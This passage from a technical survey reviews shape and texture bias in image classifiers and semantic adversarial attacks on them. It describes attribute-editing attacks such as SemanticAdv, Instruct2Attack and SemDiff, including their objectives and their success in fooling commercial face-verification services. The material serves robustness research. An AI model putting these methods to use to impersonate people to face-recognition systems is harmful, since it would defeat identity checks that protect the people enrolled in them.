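Shape bias counts only the answers that match the shape or the texture, and the excluded answers can be a large share of the total. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the same test on their own ResNet-50. The model matched the shape on 11.7 per cent of images and the texture on 48.4 per cent, which gives a shape bias of 19.5 per cent. About 40 per cent of its answers matched neither.

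Shape bias can also rise without a network getting better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, then retrained its final layers to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for a similar network trained on object labels throughout. But its answers matched the shape only slightly more often, 14.2 per cent of the time compared with 13.5. Most of the difference arose because its answers matched the texture much less often, 29.8 per cent of the time compared with 48.2.

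### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues next tried to make a network use shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. To check that this worked, they used a network that only combines evidence from patches 9 pixels wide. On ordinary ImageNet, its top five guesses included the correct label 70 per cent of the time. This fell to 10 per cent when they trained and tested it on the stylised images.

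A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the architecture does not force a network to rely on texture. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. Training on both stylised images and ordinary photographs raised it to 74.6 per cent.

Training on stylised images also seemed to make networks more robust. In tests with distortions such as added noise and reduced contrast, the network trained only on stylised images did better than an ordinary one on almost every distortion. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to its use of shape. Results were less clear on a separate benchmark of 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. The network trained on both stylised and ordinary images had an error score of 69.3, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network, but the one trained only on stylised images scored 77.3 despite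 its 81 per cent shape bias.

### What texture bias predicts about attacks

If texture bias explains why semantic attacks work, giving an object the texture of another class should fool ordinary networks, and networks with a strong shape bias should resist.

The success of tAdv, the texture-transfer attack of Bhattad and colleagues, is weak evidence for the first prediction. The attack also uses the classifier's gradients, and pixel attacks that use gradients succeed just as often without transferring any texture. The cue-conflict images are better evidence, because nobody optimised them to fool the networks under test. Hermann and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 still gave the texture's label for nearly half of them.

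tAdv's poor transfer fits the prediction less well. Geirhos and colleagues found a texture bias in ResNet-152 too, yet that network misclassified few of the tAdv images made on ResNet-50. The amount of texture may explain the difference, since tAdv adds only a little, whereas the cue-conflict images replace the surface so thoroughly that many are hard to recognise.

Testing the second prediction requires networks with a strong shape bias, and researchers have produced these in several ways.

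### Changing shape bias through data augmentation

Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. In one test, they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made up of small copies of a different letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This suggests that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' design.

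Random cropping is one cause of the reliance on texture. Standard training uses random rectangles cut from each photograph, some covering only 8 per cent of it. A crop that small often loses the object's outline but keeps its surface texture. When Hermann and colleagues cropped every photograph around its centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

Combining bigger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training had a much larger effect, raising shape bias to 62.2 per cent without any stylised images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent, while accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4 to 30.5.

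Even an ordinary network retains a lot of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze a standard ResNet-50 and trained a simple classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer. This classifier identified the shape in 66.2 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. The network's preference for texture therefore depends partly on how its final layers use this information.

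Hermann and colleagues did not attack any of these networks, so their results explain where texture bias comes from but do not show whether reducing it prevents attacks.

### Are adversarially trained networks shape-biased?

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. The table gives some of their results, as percentages, on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. The stylised column counts only images that the network classified correctly before they were stylised. The last column gives accuracy under a pixel attack with a bound of 8/255.

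| Training | Unaltered images | Stylised images | Under pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69.0 | 9.8 | 0 |
| On pixel attacks, 1/255 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 1.7 |
| On pixel attacks, 4/255 | 72.2 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| On pixel attacks, 8/255 | 66.4 | 19.8 | 31.2 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so Zhang and Zhu included a deliberately undertrained network for a fairer comparison. The adversarially trained networks did about twice as well as that network on stylised images. They usually did worse than ordinary networks when Zhang and Zhu cut the pictures into squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys shape but keeps most of the texture. Both results suggest adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape.

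But the table gives little reason to think that this makes them robust. The network trained with a bound of 1/255 did best on stylised images but had almost no resistance to the pixel attack. Raising the bound to 8/255 greatly improved that resistance and slightly lowered accuracy on stylised images.

The term "shape-biased" may also suggest too much about how these networks work inside. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that individual hidden units in robust networks were neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased. Most were generalists that detect low-level features.

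Adversarially trained networks resist texture transfer a little. In Xu and colleagues' test, tAdv fooled such a network less often than an ordinary one. These networks do not reliably resist recolouring. Hosseini and Poovendran's hue–saturation shift fooled Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on most images. The second prediction therefore has weak support for texture and none for colour. Even the support for texture is ambiguous, because adversarial training changes much more than shape bias.

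### Shape bias without robustness

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated shape bias from other effects of stylised training. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, each with a different kind of image added to the ordinary photographs. One kind was edge maps, line drawings that an edge-detection network made from the photographs. These keep an object's outline and remove its texture.

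All the networks scored about 87 per cent on unaltered photographs. The table gives their classifications of 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and their average accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption.

| Images added in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
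| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias but made the network slightly less robust. Training on the blended images gave the best robustness, even though it produced the lowest shape bias of the four altered training sets. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylised images help because they add variety to the training data, and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a by-product.

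Mummadi and colleagues ranked the networks by the number of shape answers, and so described the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. Geirhos and colleagues' ratio reverses that order, because the network trained on stylised photographs almost never chose the texture. The conclusion holds under either measure, but it applies to corruptions such as noise and frost. Mummadi and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks.

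### The 2025 challenge to texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disputed the original finding itself. They made three criticisms of the cue-conflict experiment:

- The "texture" also carries colour and pieces of shape. A chair texture, for example, contains recognisable parts of chairs.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture's class more of the picture.
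- People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs in these conditions, and people now chose from written category names.

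The table gives accuracy in each condition as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

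The basic ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28 per cent when the 6-by-6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced this reliance, and CLIP's results were close to those of people.

The shuffle suppressed shape more strongly than the filter suppressed texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a typical image, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. Part of the gap between 80 and 28 may therefore reflect how much information each method removed. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could itself confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods remove features incompletely and can add artefacts.

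The two experiments also differ in that Burgert and colleagues measured reliance, meaning how much accuracy a network loses without a feature, while Geirhos and colleagues measured preference, meaning which feature decides the answer when two disagree. A network could lose little accuracy without texture and still follow a misleading texture. Attacks such as tAdv add misleading texture, so they more closely resemble Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict experiment, despite that experiment's flaws. Burgert and colleagues' result does undermine the broader claim that ImageNet networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

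How much a network relies on texture also depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other collections, networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

### A second attempt to measure the bias

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found problems with both experiments. They had 88 people identify the shapes and textures in the cue-conflict images. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people cannot tell what a texture is supposed to be, a network's failure to classify the image by that texture is weak evidence about which cue it relies on.

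Limiting the answers to 16 categories also affects the result. When Kim and colleagues allowed any ImageNet label as an answer, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape on 4 per cent of images and the texture on 21 per cent, compared with 20 and 30 per cent with the restricted list. They also object that Burgert's method does not fully account for fine texture and still produces a ratio.

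They built a new set of 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clock, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberry, have a distinctive texture. They scored each image as 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among the network's predictions. Shape sensitivity is the average score on the shape images, and texture sensitivity is the average on the texture images. A network that ranks the correct label first, second and fourth on three shape images has a shape sensitivity of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

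By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training did not significantly change the preference and did not increase sensitivity to shape or texture. This contradicts the view that adversarially trained networks are robust because they have learned to use shape.

Kim and colleagues' result supports Burgert and colleagues' main conclusion, but it doesn't show how a network responds to misleading texture, because each image in the new set shows only a shape or only a texture and the two never conflict. Kim and colleagues also chose categories and images to make both cues easy to recognise, which may partly explain a preference near 0.5.

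### Shape bias in multimodal models

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested multimodal models on the original cue-conflict images. When the models chose from a list of 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from about 53 to 74 per cent, well above ResNet-50's 22 but below people's 96. Many of these models process images with a version of CLIP, which has a shape bias of about 60 per cent by itself.

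The language part of these models also affects the result. The models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above that of the image encoders they were built on. In three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined more closely, nearly all the confidence in the final answer went to either shape or texture, even though the encoder's output contained information about both.

Rewording the question could move the bias further, to as low as 49 per cent or as high as 72, with little effect on accuracy. People are similarly hard to redirect. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70 per cent.

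These were models from 2023 and early 2024. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) covers a wider set of visual biases, including spatial and colour ones, and finds that multimodal models differ greatly from one another and often don't match people. Prompts could push some biases in any direction but did not change others.

A higher shape bias has not made these models safe from semantic attacks. The optimised lighting attack worked on LLaVA-1.5, one of the models in Gavrikov and colleagues' study. However, light can also hide edges, so that attack does not test shape bias alone.

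### Why colour attacks need another explanation

A hue shift leaves an object's outline and surface pattern largely intact, so a network that used only shape or only texture should still classify the object correctly. Some colour attacks alter lightness enough to disturb both, but a preference for one over the other cannot explain why a change of colour fools a network.

Networks also cope fairly well without colour. Geirhos and colleagues' networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones, and Burgert and colleagues' basic ResNet-50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy. As with texture, though, a network that copes without colour can still be misled by the wrong colour. The blue road in Bhattad and colleagues' "tench" picture may have misled the classifier where a grey road would not have.

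The cue-conflict experiment may have counted some of this sensitivity to colour as texture bias. A cat with elephant skin is usually also grey, so a network that classifies it as an elephant could be responding to the colour or the texture. Repeating the experiment with greyscale images would help separate the two.

The scale of the change may also explain the failures. Zhang and Zhu filtered the Caltech-256 photographs to keep either coarse structure or fine detail. When only coarse structure remained, an ordinary network still correctly classified 15.8 per cent of the photographs it had originally got right, and an adversarially trained one 71.1 per cent. When only fine detail remained, the figures were 16.5 and 3.6 per cent. Adversarial training thus seems to make networks depend on coarse structure, which recolouring a whole object or scene changes. Yuan and colleagues similarly attribute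 the success of colour attacks to networks' vulnerability to certain large-scale patterns.

This could explain why training on pixel attacks gives so little protection against large colour shifts. It is still a conjecture, because Zhang and Zhu's filters affected brightness and colour together. Filtering out coarse colour and coarse brightness separately would show which one adversarially trained networks depend on.

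## Editing attributes with generative models

A colour filter can turn hair purple, but adding a fringe or a pair of glasses requires a generative model, a neural network that has learned to produce images. Many of these models can change one named attribute of an existing photograph, and an attacker can search through their settings for a version that a classifier misclassifies.

The generator helps keep the picture believable because it has learned what faces or scenes usually look like. But it also redraws every pixel, so when a classifier fails on a face with added glasses, the cause may be the glasses or some other faint detail that the generator added.

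### Searching over attribute values

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) builds most of its attacks on Fader Networks. In a Fader Network, an encoder turns a face into a content code, a list of numbers meant to describe everything except the chosen attributes. A decoder then redraws the face from that code and a separate value for each attribute. During training, another network learns to predict the attributes from the content code while the encoder learns to prevent this, so the decoder has to rely on the separate values.

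The attack is white-box. It keeps the content code fixed and changes only the attribute values a:

minimise over a: max(0, score of the original label − highest other score), for the image G(x, a)

G is the generator and x the original photograph. The attack follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the values in a, and stops when the label changes. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero for an image that the classifier still gets right.)

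The generator and a limit on the attribute values are meant to keep the edited images plausible. According to the supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, each value in a Fader Network had to stay between −3 and 3. This limit is loose because the training photographs are labelled only for whether an attribute is present or absent, so a value of 3 for "eyeglasses" goes well beyond what represents an ordinary pair.

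### The effect of allowing more attributes

The main target was a small network that labels faces as male or female. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 99.7 per cent according to the paper and 95.6 per cent according to the supplement. The table shows its accuracy on 500 faces after the attack. For comparison, the last column gives its accuracy when the attacker tries ten random settings and keeps the worst.

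| Generator | Attributes the attacker may change | Optimised (%) | Worst of ten random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, one attribute | Eyeglasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, one attribute | Age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Fader, one attribute | Nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Fader, three attributes | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, three attributes | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
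| Three Faders in sequence | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4 | 40.4 |

Attacks using a single Fader Network were much stronger when they edited three attributes instead of one. This also held for an age classifier, whose accuracy fell to 48–70 per cent with one attribute and 7–28 per cent with three.

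The pattern does not hold for all generators. Changing nose shape alone worked slightly better than changing nose shape, age and eyeglasses through three networks in sequence, even though the attacker could have left age and eyeglasses unchanged. With AttGAN, another attribute editor, ten random guesses worked better than the optimiser when there were five attributes to adjust. Both results suggest that the search often missed the most damaging settings. AttGAN's attribute values also had to stay between −1 and 1, which limited the changes the attacker could make.

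Joshi and colleagues support the role of extra attributes with a theorem about a much simpler case. Two classes of points form clusters with spread σ, a linear classifier separates them, and the attacker may move each point along k fixed directions without changing any coordinate by more than ε. If the classifier is good enough, its error under attack satisfies:

error ≤ exp(−(m − k × c × ε)² / (2σ²))

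Here m measures how well the classifier's direction matches the true difference between the classes, and c depends on the attacker's directions. If m is 3, c × ε is 0.2 and σ is 1, the error is at most 2 per cent with one direction and 20 per cent with six. The guarantee weakens as k grows, but a higher upper limit on the error does not prove that a real attack gets stronger.

The paper also claims an advantage over projected gradient descent, which left the classifier 26.2 per cent accurate, compared with 1.0 per cent for the best attribute attack. That comparison is weak because the pixel attack was probably badly tuned. It had an L-infinity bound of 1.74, and the supplement describes pixel values that run from −1 to 1, so it could have replaced almost any face with almost any other, yet it failed on a quarter of the images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, with the same bound, reduced accuracy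 to zero. None of the target networks had adversarial training.

### Blending the original and the edited face

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2020) gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust. It uses StarGAN, a generator that redraws a face to match a list of attributes. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues chose 17 attributes that they considered unrelated to identity, mostly facial expressions and hair colours.

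For one attribute, such as blonde hair, the generator's encoder processes the face twice, once with the original attributes and once with the new one. This gives two sets of internal features, which the attack mixes:

f* = β × f(original) + (1 − β) × f(edited)

β has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every feature at every position. If a feature is 2 in the original and 5 in the edited version, β = 0.25 makes it 4.25. The decoder then turns the mixture into a picture.

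The main target was face verification, in which a network converts each face into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. The attacker wants a photograph of one person to match another:

minimise over β: max(κ, distance to the other person's face) + λ × sum of squared differences between neighbouring values of β

κ is the distance at which the system accepts a match, so the first term stops falling once the attack has succeeded. The second is a smoothness penalty. It encourages whole patches of the picture to use the same mixture, in place of a different one at each point.

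Under the plausibility constraint, therefore, every feature must lie between its original and edited values, and the mixture should vary smoothly. These requirements do not make the attack low-dimensional. In a version for street scenes, the blended layer has 1,024 channels on a 16-by-16 grid, or 262,144 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the picture itself.

### SemanticAdv against face systems

Qiu and colleagues attacked four verification networks with photographs of 1,280 people. They used two main settings for the verification threshold κ, one that wrongly accepts about one pair of strangers in 1,000 and a stricter one that accepts one in 10,000. When the attacker could pick the best of the 17 attributes, every attack succeeded at both settings. Averaged over attributes, the success rate was at least 99 per cent at the looser setting and between 77 and 96 per cent at the stricter one.

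Edits to skin tone worked better than edits to the mouth or eyebrows. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks handle local shape better than colour. A simpler explanation may be that blending can only change features that differ between the two versions of the face, and paler skin alters much more of the picture than an open mouth does.

The images also transferred to commercial services. The table gives the percentage of attacked faces that each service accepted as the other person. The attacker made the images on one ResNet-101, pushing them well inside its threshold, without querying the services.

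| Images | Face++, looser setting | Face++, stricter setting | AliYun, looser setting | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Attribute edit without optimisation | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner pixel attack | 37.2 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 3.1 |
| Attribute edit, then Carlini–Wagner | 47.5 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 5.6 |
| Best other pixel attack | 56.1 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 12.0 |
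| SemanticAdv | 67.7 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 15.6 |

Transfer depended on that extra margin. Of the images that only just met the stricter threshold on the network they were made for, at most 0.5 per cent also met it on another network.

The margin also made the pictures look worse. In one study, 77 people saw an original and an altered face for two seconds and chose the one that looked more reasonable. They chose SemanticAdv's version 45 per cent of the time at the looser setting, but 39 per cent of the time for the images that attacked the commercial services. They chose Carlini–Wagner images made with the same extra margin 30 per cent of the time.

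The evidence on defences is more limited. JPEG compression, blurring and reduced colour depth stopped fewer SemanticAdv images than Carlini–Wagner images. A detector that looks for inconsistencies between facial attributes and the network's prediction flagged 8 per cent of SemanticAdv images and 10 per cent of ordinary ones, so it was no better than guessing.

Qiu and colleagues tested adversarial training on a separate ResNet-50 that recognises only ten people. After training with a bound of 8/255, it was 86.7 per cent accurate on unaltered faces, 46.7 per cent under a pixel attack and 10 per cent under SemanticAdv. These figures match 26, 14 and 3 correct answers out of 30, so the test set was probably tiny. The gap between 14 and 3 is hard to attribute to chance, but it provides little evidence about robust face recognition at a realistic scale.

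SemanticAdv can also disturb networks that locate things in a picture. One attack was designed to make a face-landmark detector report eyes rotated by 90 degrees. Before the attack, the average distance between the detector's points and the false target was 28.0 per cent of the size of the face. It fell to 8.6 per cent when the edit added eyeglasses, but only to 23.4 per cent when it arched the eyebrows. In a street scene, the attack inserted a car beside a pedestrian, and a network that labels every pixel then missed the pedestrian. Another inserted car led the network to label a cyclist as a pedestrian. These street scenes are single examples without a success rate, and adding a car is a larger change than editing an attribute.

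### Edits from written instructions

StarGAN and Fader Networks can change only a fixed set of attributes, and they work best on images with a consistent layout, such as aligned faces. Diffusion models removed both limits. *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits any photograph according to an instruction such as "make it in snow".

At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise it should remove. InstructPix2Pix makes this prediction three times: without any guidance (e0), with the photograph (eP), and with both the photograph and the text (ePT). An ordinary edit adds weighted differences between them. Instruct2Attack multiplies those differences by two sets of numbers, α and β:

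e = e0 + 1.5 × α × (eP − e0) + 7.5 × β × (ePT − eP)

If every number in α and β is 1, the result is the ordinary edit. Lowering a value in α weakens the pull of the original photograph at that position, and lowering one in β weakens the instruction. Each set contains 4,096 numbers between 0 and 1. The attack adjusts them with up to 200 gradient steps:

maximise over α and β: classification loss − 100 × max(0, d − 0.3)

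Here d is the LPIPS distance between the original and the edited picture. A picture at a distance of 0.35 gets a penalty of 5, and one below 0.3 gets none. Ordinary edits had an average distance of 0.29, so the 0.3 limit allows about as much change as a typical edit makes. A final adjustment brings any picture still over the limit back within it.

Liu and colleagues tested five instructions on each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Four of them, for night, snow, a sketch and a vintage photo, were the same for every photograph. GPT-4 wrote the fifth from a caption of the picture and was prompted not to change the object's category. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the Instruct2Attack figures are averages over the instructions. The pixel attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a bound of 4/255.

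| Classifier | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 64.0 | 35.0 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 85.1 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 78.9 | 59.6 | 5.0 |
| Swin-L, ordinary, with DiffPure | 81.4 | 81.0 | 55.2 |

The adversarially trained Swin-L, then at the top of a public ranking of robust ImageNet classifiers, did slightly worse here than the ordinary version. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training lowers accuracy on natural images.

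DiffPure, which uses another diffusion model to clean each image before classification, helped much more, but the attacker in the table did not take it into account. In a smaller test with 200 photographs, an attack that did so cut the accuracy of a protected ResNet-50 from 52.5 to 9.0 per cent. A pixel attack that also accounted for DiffPure left the accuracy at 56.0 per cent.

### Does the edit itself fool the classifier?

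If snow or blonde hair causes the mistake, an ordinary edit should often cause it too. Both papers include this comparison, and the ordinary edit has very little effect in either.

For SemanticAdv, Qiu and colleagues ran the generator without the attack. Reconstructed faces matched the target person at most 0.23 per cent of the time, and edited faces at most 0.31 per cent, even when the attacker could choose the best of 17 attributes. They also tried blending the attribute values with a single number, which can only make the hair more or less blonde. That succeeded on at most 0.31 per cent of faces, whereas blending the features succeeded on all of them.

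The attack therefore succeeds because of the pattern that the optimiser introduces into the features, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, rather than because of the generator's ordinary flaws or the named attribute. Calling it "an attack by hair colour" would be misleading. It also differs from adding pixel noise to an edited photograph, which transferred less well to every commercial service tested.

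The equivalent test for Instruct2Attack used 500 photographs, the instruction "make it in snow" and ordinary classifiers. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Unaltered | Ordinary snow edit | Only β optimised | Only α optimised | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.0 | 81.4 | 51.6 | 35.4 | 13.4 |
| Swin-L | 82.4 | 82.4 | 54.2 | 36.0 | 8.8 |

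Snow alone did not lower Swin-L's accuracy. Liu and colleagues believe the failures reflect gaps in training data, where snowy and night-time scenes are rare, but their own comparison counts against this because optimising α lowered accuracy more than optimising β did. Since α controls how closely the picture follows the original photograph, some of the drop may come from distorting the object rather than from the weather around it.

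Fine detail probably matters in many of these images, as two other results also suggest. With the LPIPS limit cut to 0.1, about a third of the distance of a typical edit, the attack still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.6 to 15.6 per cent. DiffPure, which removes faint detail but is unlikely to remove something as large as a field of snow, raised Swin-L's accuracy under attack from 8.4 to 55.2 per cent. However, the attack stops at the first wrong label, as ColorFool does, which could also make its images fragile.

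Changing attribute values leaves less room for hidden patterns. Joshi and colleagues adjusted at most six values. With a single Fader Network, accuracy stayed at 81 per cent or more under the worst of ten random settings, so neither reconstruction nor a typical edit caused many mistakes. The classifier also labelled some faces correctly despite severe visible flaws. Extreme values could produce more damaging kinds of flaw, but the optimiser cannot place them pixel by pixel. The evidence for AttGAN is less clear, because random edits fooled the classifier on most faces and Joshi and colleagues report no result for reconstruction alone.

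Song and colleagues' search over written edits has a similar advantage, because it never tunes the generator's internal numbers against the classifier. Many of those edits also worked on other photographs, which a pattern fitted to one picture would not explain.

### Attributes trained to fool the classifier

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, returned to a short list of named attributes, this time inside a diffusion model. Their attack generates a new picture from random noise instead of editing a given photograph. For each attribute, it trains a small network to shift the diffusion model's deepest features in a direction that matches a change in words, such as from "face" to "smiling face". CLIP measures the match:

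direction loss = 1 − cosine(change in the image, change in the text)

The loss is 0 when the two changes point the same way in CLIP's feature space. Two further terms keep the picture close to the unedited version and push the target classifier towards the wrong label.

The attack then combines several attributes by choosing a weight w for each one at each early step of the generation:

minimise over w: loss(f, wrong label) + λ1 × loss(g, original label) + λ2 × sum of |w|

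f is the classifier under attack and g is a second classifier, VGG-16, which must still recognise the original class. The last term favours several small edits over one large one. The plausibility constraint is thus a penalty on the weights and the opinion of another network.

SemDiff made both ResNet-50 and ViT classify every generated woman's face as male. On ImageNet classes, it caused the intended wrong label at least 97 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues report that it also gets past detectors, image-cleaning methods and adversarial training.

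SemDiff has only a few weights to choose, like the simple search of 2019, but its attribute directions are trained to fool the classifier before that search begins. A direction called "tanned" may therefore darken the complexion and also make some other change that leads the network to predict "male". Training the same directions without the classifier term and comparing success rates would help to separate the two effects.

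### When the edit changes the label or the person

Some of SemDiff's attributes are features of the wrong class. To make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, SemDiff can give the dog a cat's fur, short snout and pointed ears. For faces, the attributes include a strong jawline and bushy eyebrows, which Dai and colleagues say correspond to the male class. With enough of these edits, people might change their answer too, in which case the classifier's new answer would not be a mistake.

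VGG-16 is meant to prevent this, but it is a weak substitute for a person. It is only 71.6 per cent accurate on ImageNet, and a network that relies on the same cues as the target may fail on the same images. The moustache in Joshi and colleagues' AttGAN attack raises a similar problem for a classifier that distinguishes men's faces from women's.

Written editing instructions can change an image's correct label by adding an object. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an instruction generated by GPT-4 is to add a teddy bear to a photograph of a baby's crib. ImageNet has a label for teddy bears, so "teddy" would then be a correct answer.

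In face verification the correct label is the person's identity, so the edit must not change it. Edits to hair colour and glasses are fairly safe, but edits to nose shape, eye shape and apparent age are not, although they are acceptable when the task is to tell men from women. SemanticAdv avoids the riskiest attributes, and its ordinary edits fail to fool the verifier, which shows that changing an attribute does not turn one person into another.

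It is harder to judge whether the optimised faces still show the same person. The attack pulls each face towards the network's representation of a particular stranger. Every feature stays between two versions of the original face, but hundreds of thousands of features are mixed separately, and together they may not produce that person's face. The 77 participants judged only which picture looked more reasonable. To test identity, researchers could show people the altered face beside other photographs of both individuals and ask which person it depicts.

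## Using edited images to find what a model relies on

Researchers can also use image editors to find out what a classifier relies on. They change one attribute of a photograph, keep everything else fixed and measure how the prediction changes. If a classifier's confidence in "dog sled" drops sharply when grass replaces the snow, it was probably relying on the snow. Snow would then be a spurious feature, one that is correlated with a label in the training data but does not define the object.

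### Measuring the effect of one attribute

Write xi for a photograph, xi′ for its edited copy, yi for the correct label and p(yi | xi) for the probability that the classifier gives that label. The effect of the edit over n photographs is:

effect = (1/n) × sum over i of [p(yi | xi) − p(yi | xi′)]

Here is an invented example with four photographs of dog sleds.

| Photograph | Probability of "dog sled" on snow | On grass | Drop |
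|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The average drop is 0.20. If the classifier answers "dog sled" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent. Accuracy doesn't reflect the first photograph's large drop, because the label stays the same. Some studies average the size of each change regardless of direction, which gives 0.225 here. That average doesn't distinguish a feature that supports the label from one that moves predictions up and down at random.

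Researchers compare each photograph with its own edited copy because real photographs of sleds on grass may also differ in lighting, camera angle and breed of dog. But an editor that redraws the picture can change the classifier's output even without the intended edit, so researchers also pass the photographs through the editor without requesting a change. If that alone lowered the probability by 0.05, only 0.15 of the 0.20 drop could be attributed to the missing snow.

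### ImageNet-E: background, size, position and direction

For *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes, using existing outlines of each animal. They chose animals because animals more often appear against uncluttered backgrounds, and avoided people because their diffusion model generated people poorly. Each photograph has ten edited versions and one unedited reconstruction, for a total of 47,872 images.

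The diffusion model changes a background by redrawing the picture in small steps, and the method puts the original animal back after each step. A term in the process makes the background plainer or busier (a busy picture has strong patterns at many scales). Other edits cut the animal out, fill the gap, and blend the animal back in at a new size, position or angle.

Two automated detectors of unusual images scored the edited images much like ordinary ImageNet photographs. Reconstructing the photographs without editing them lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. The table gives accuracy on the original photographs in per cent, then the drop in percentage points after each edit. The last column gives the average drop across all ten edits.

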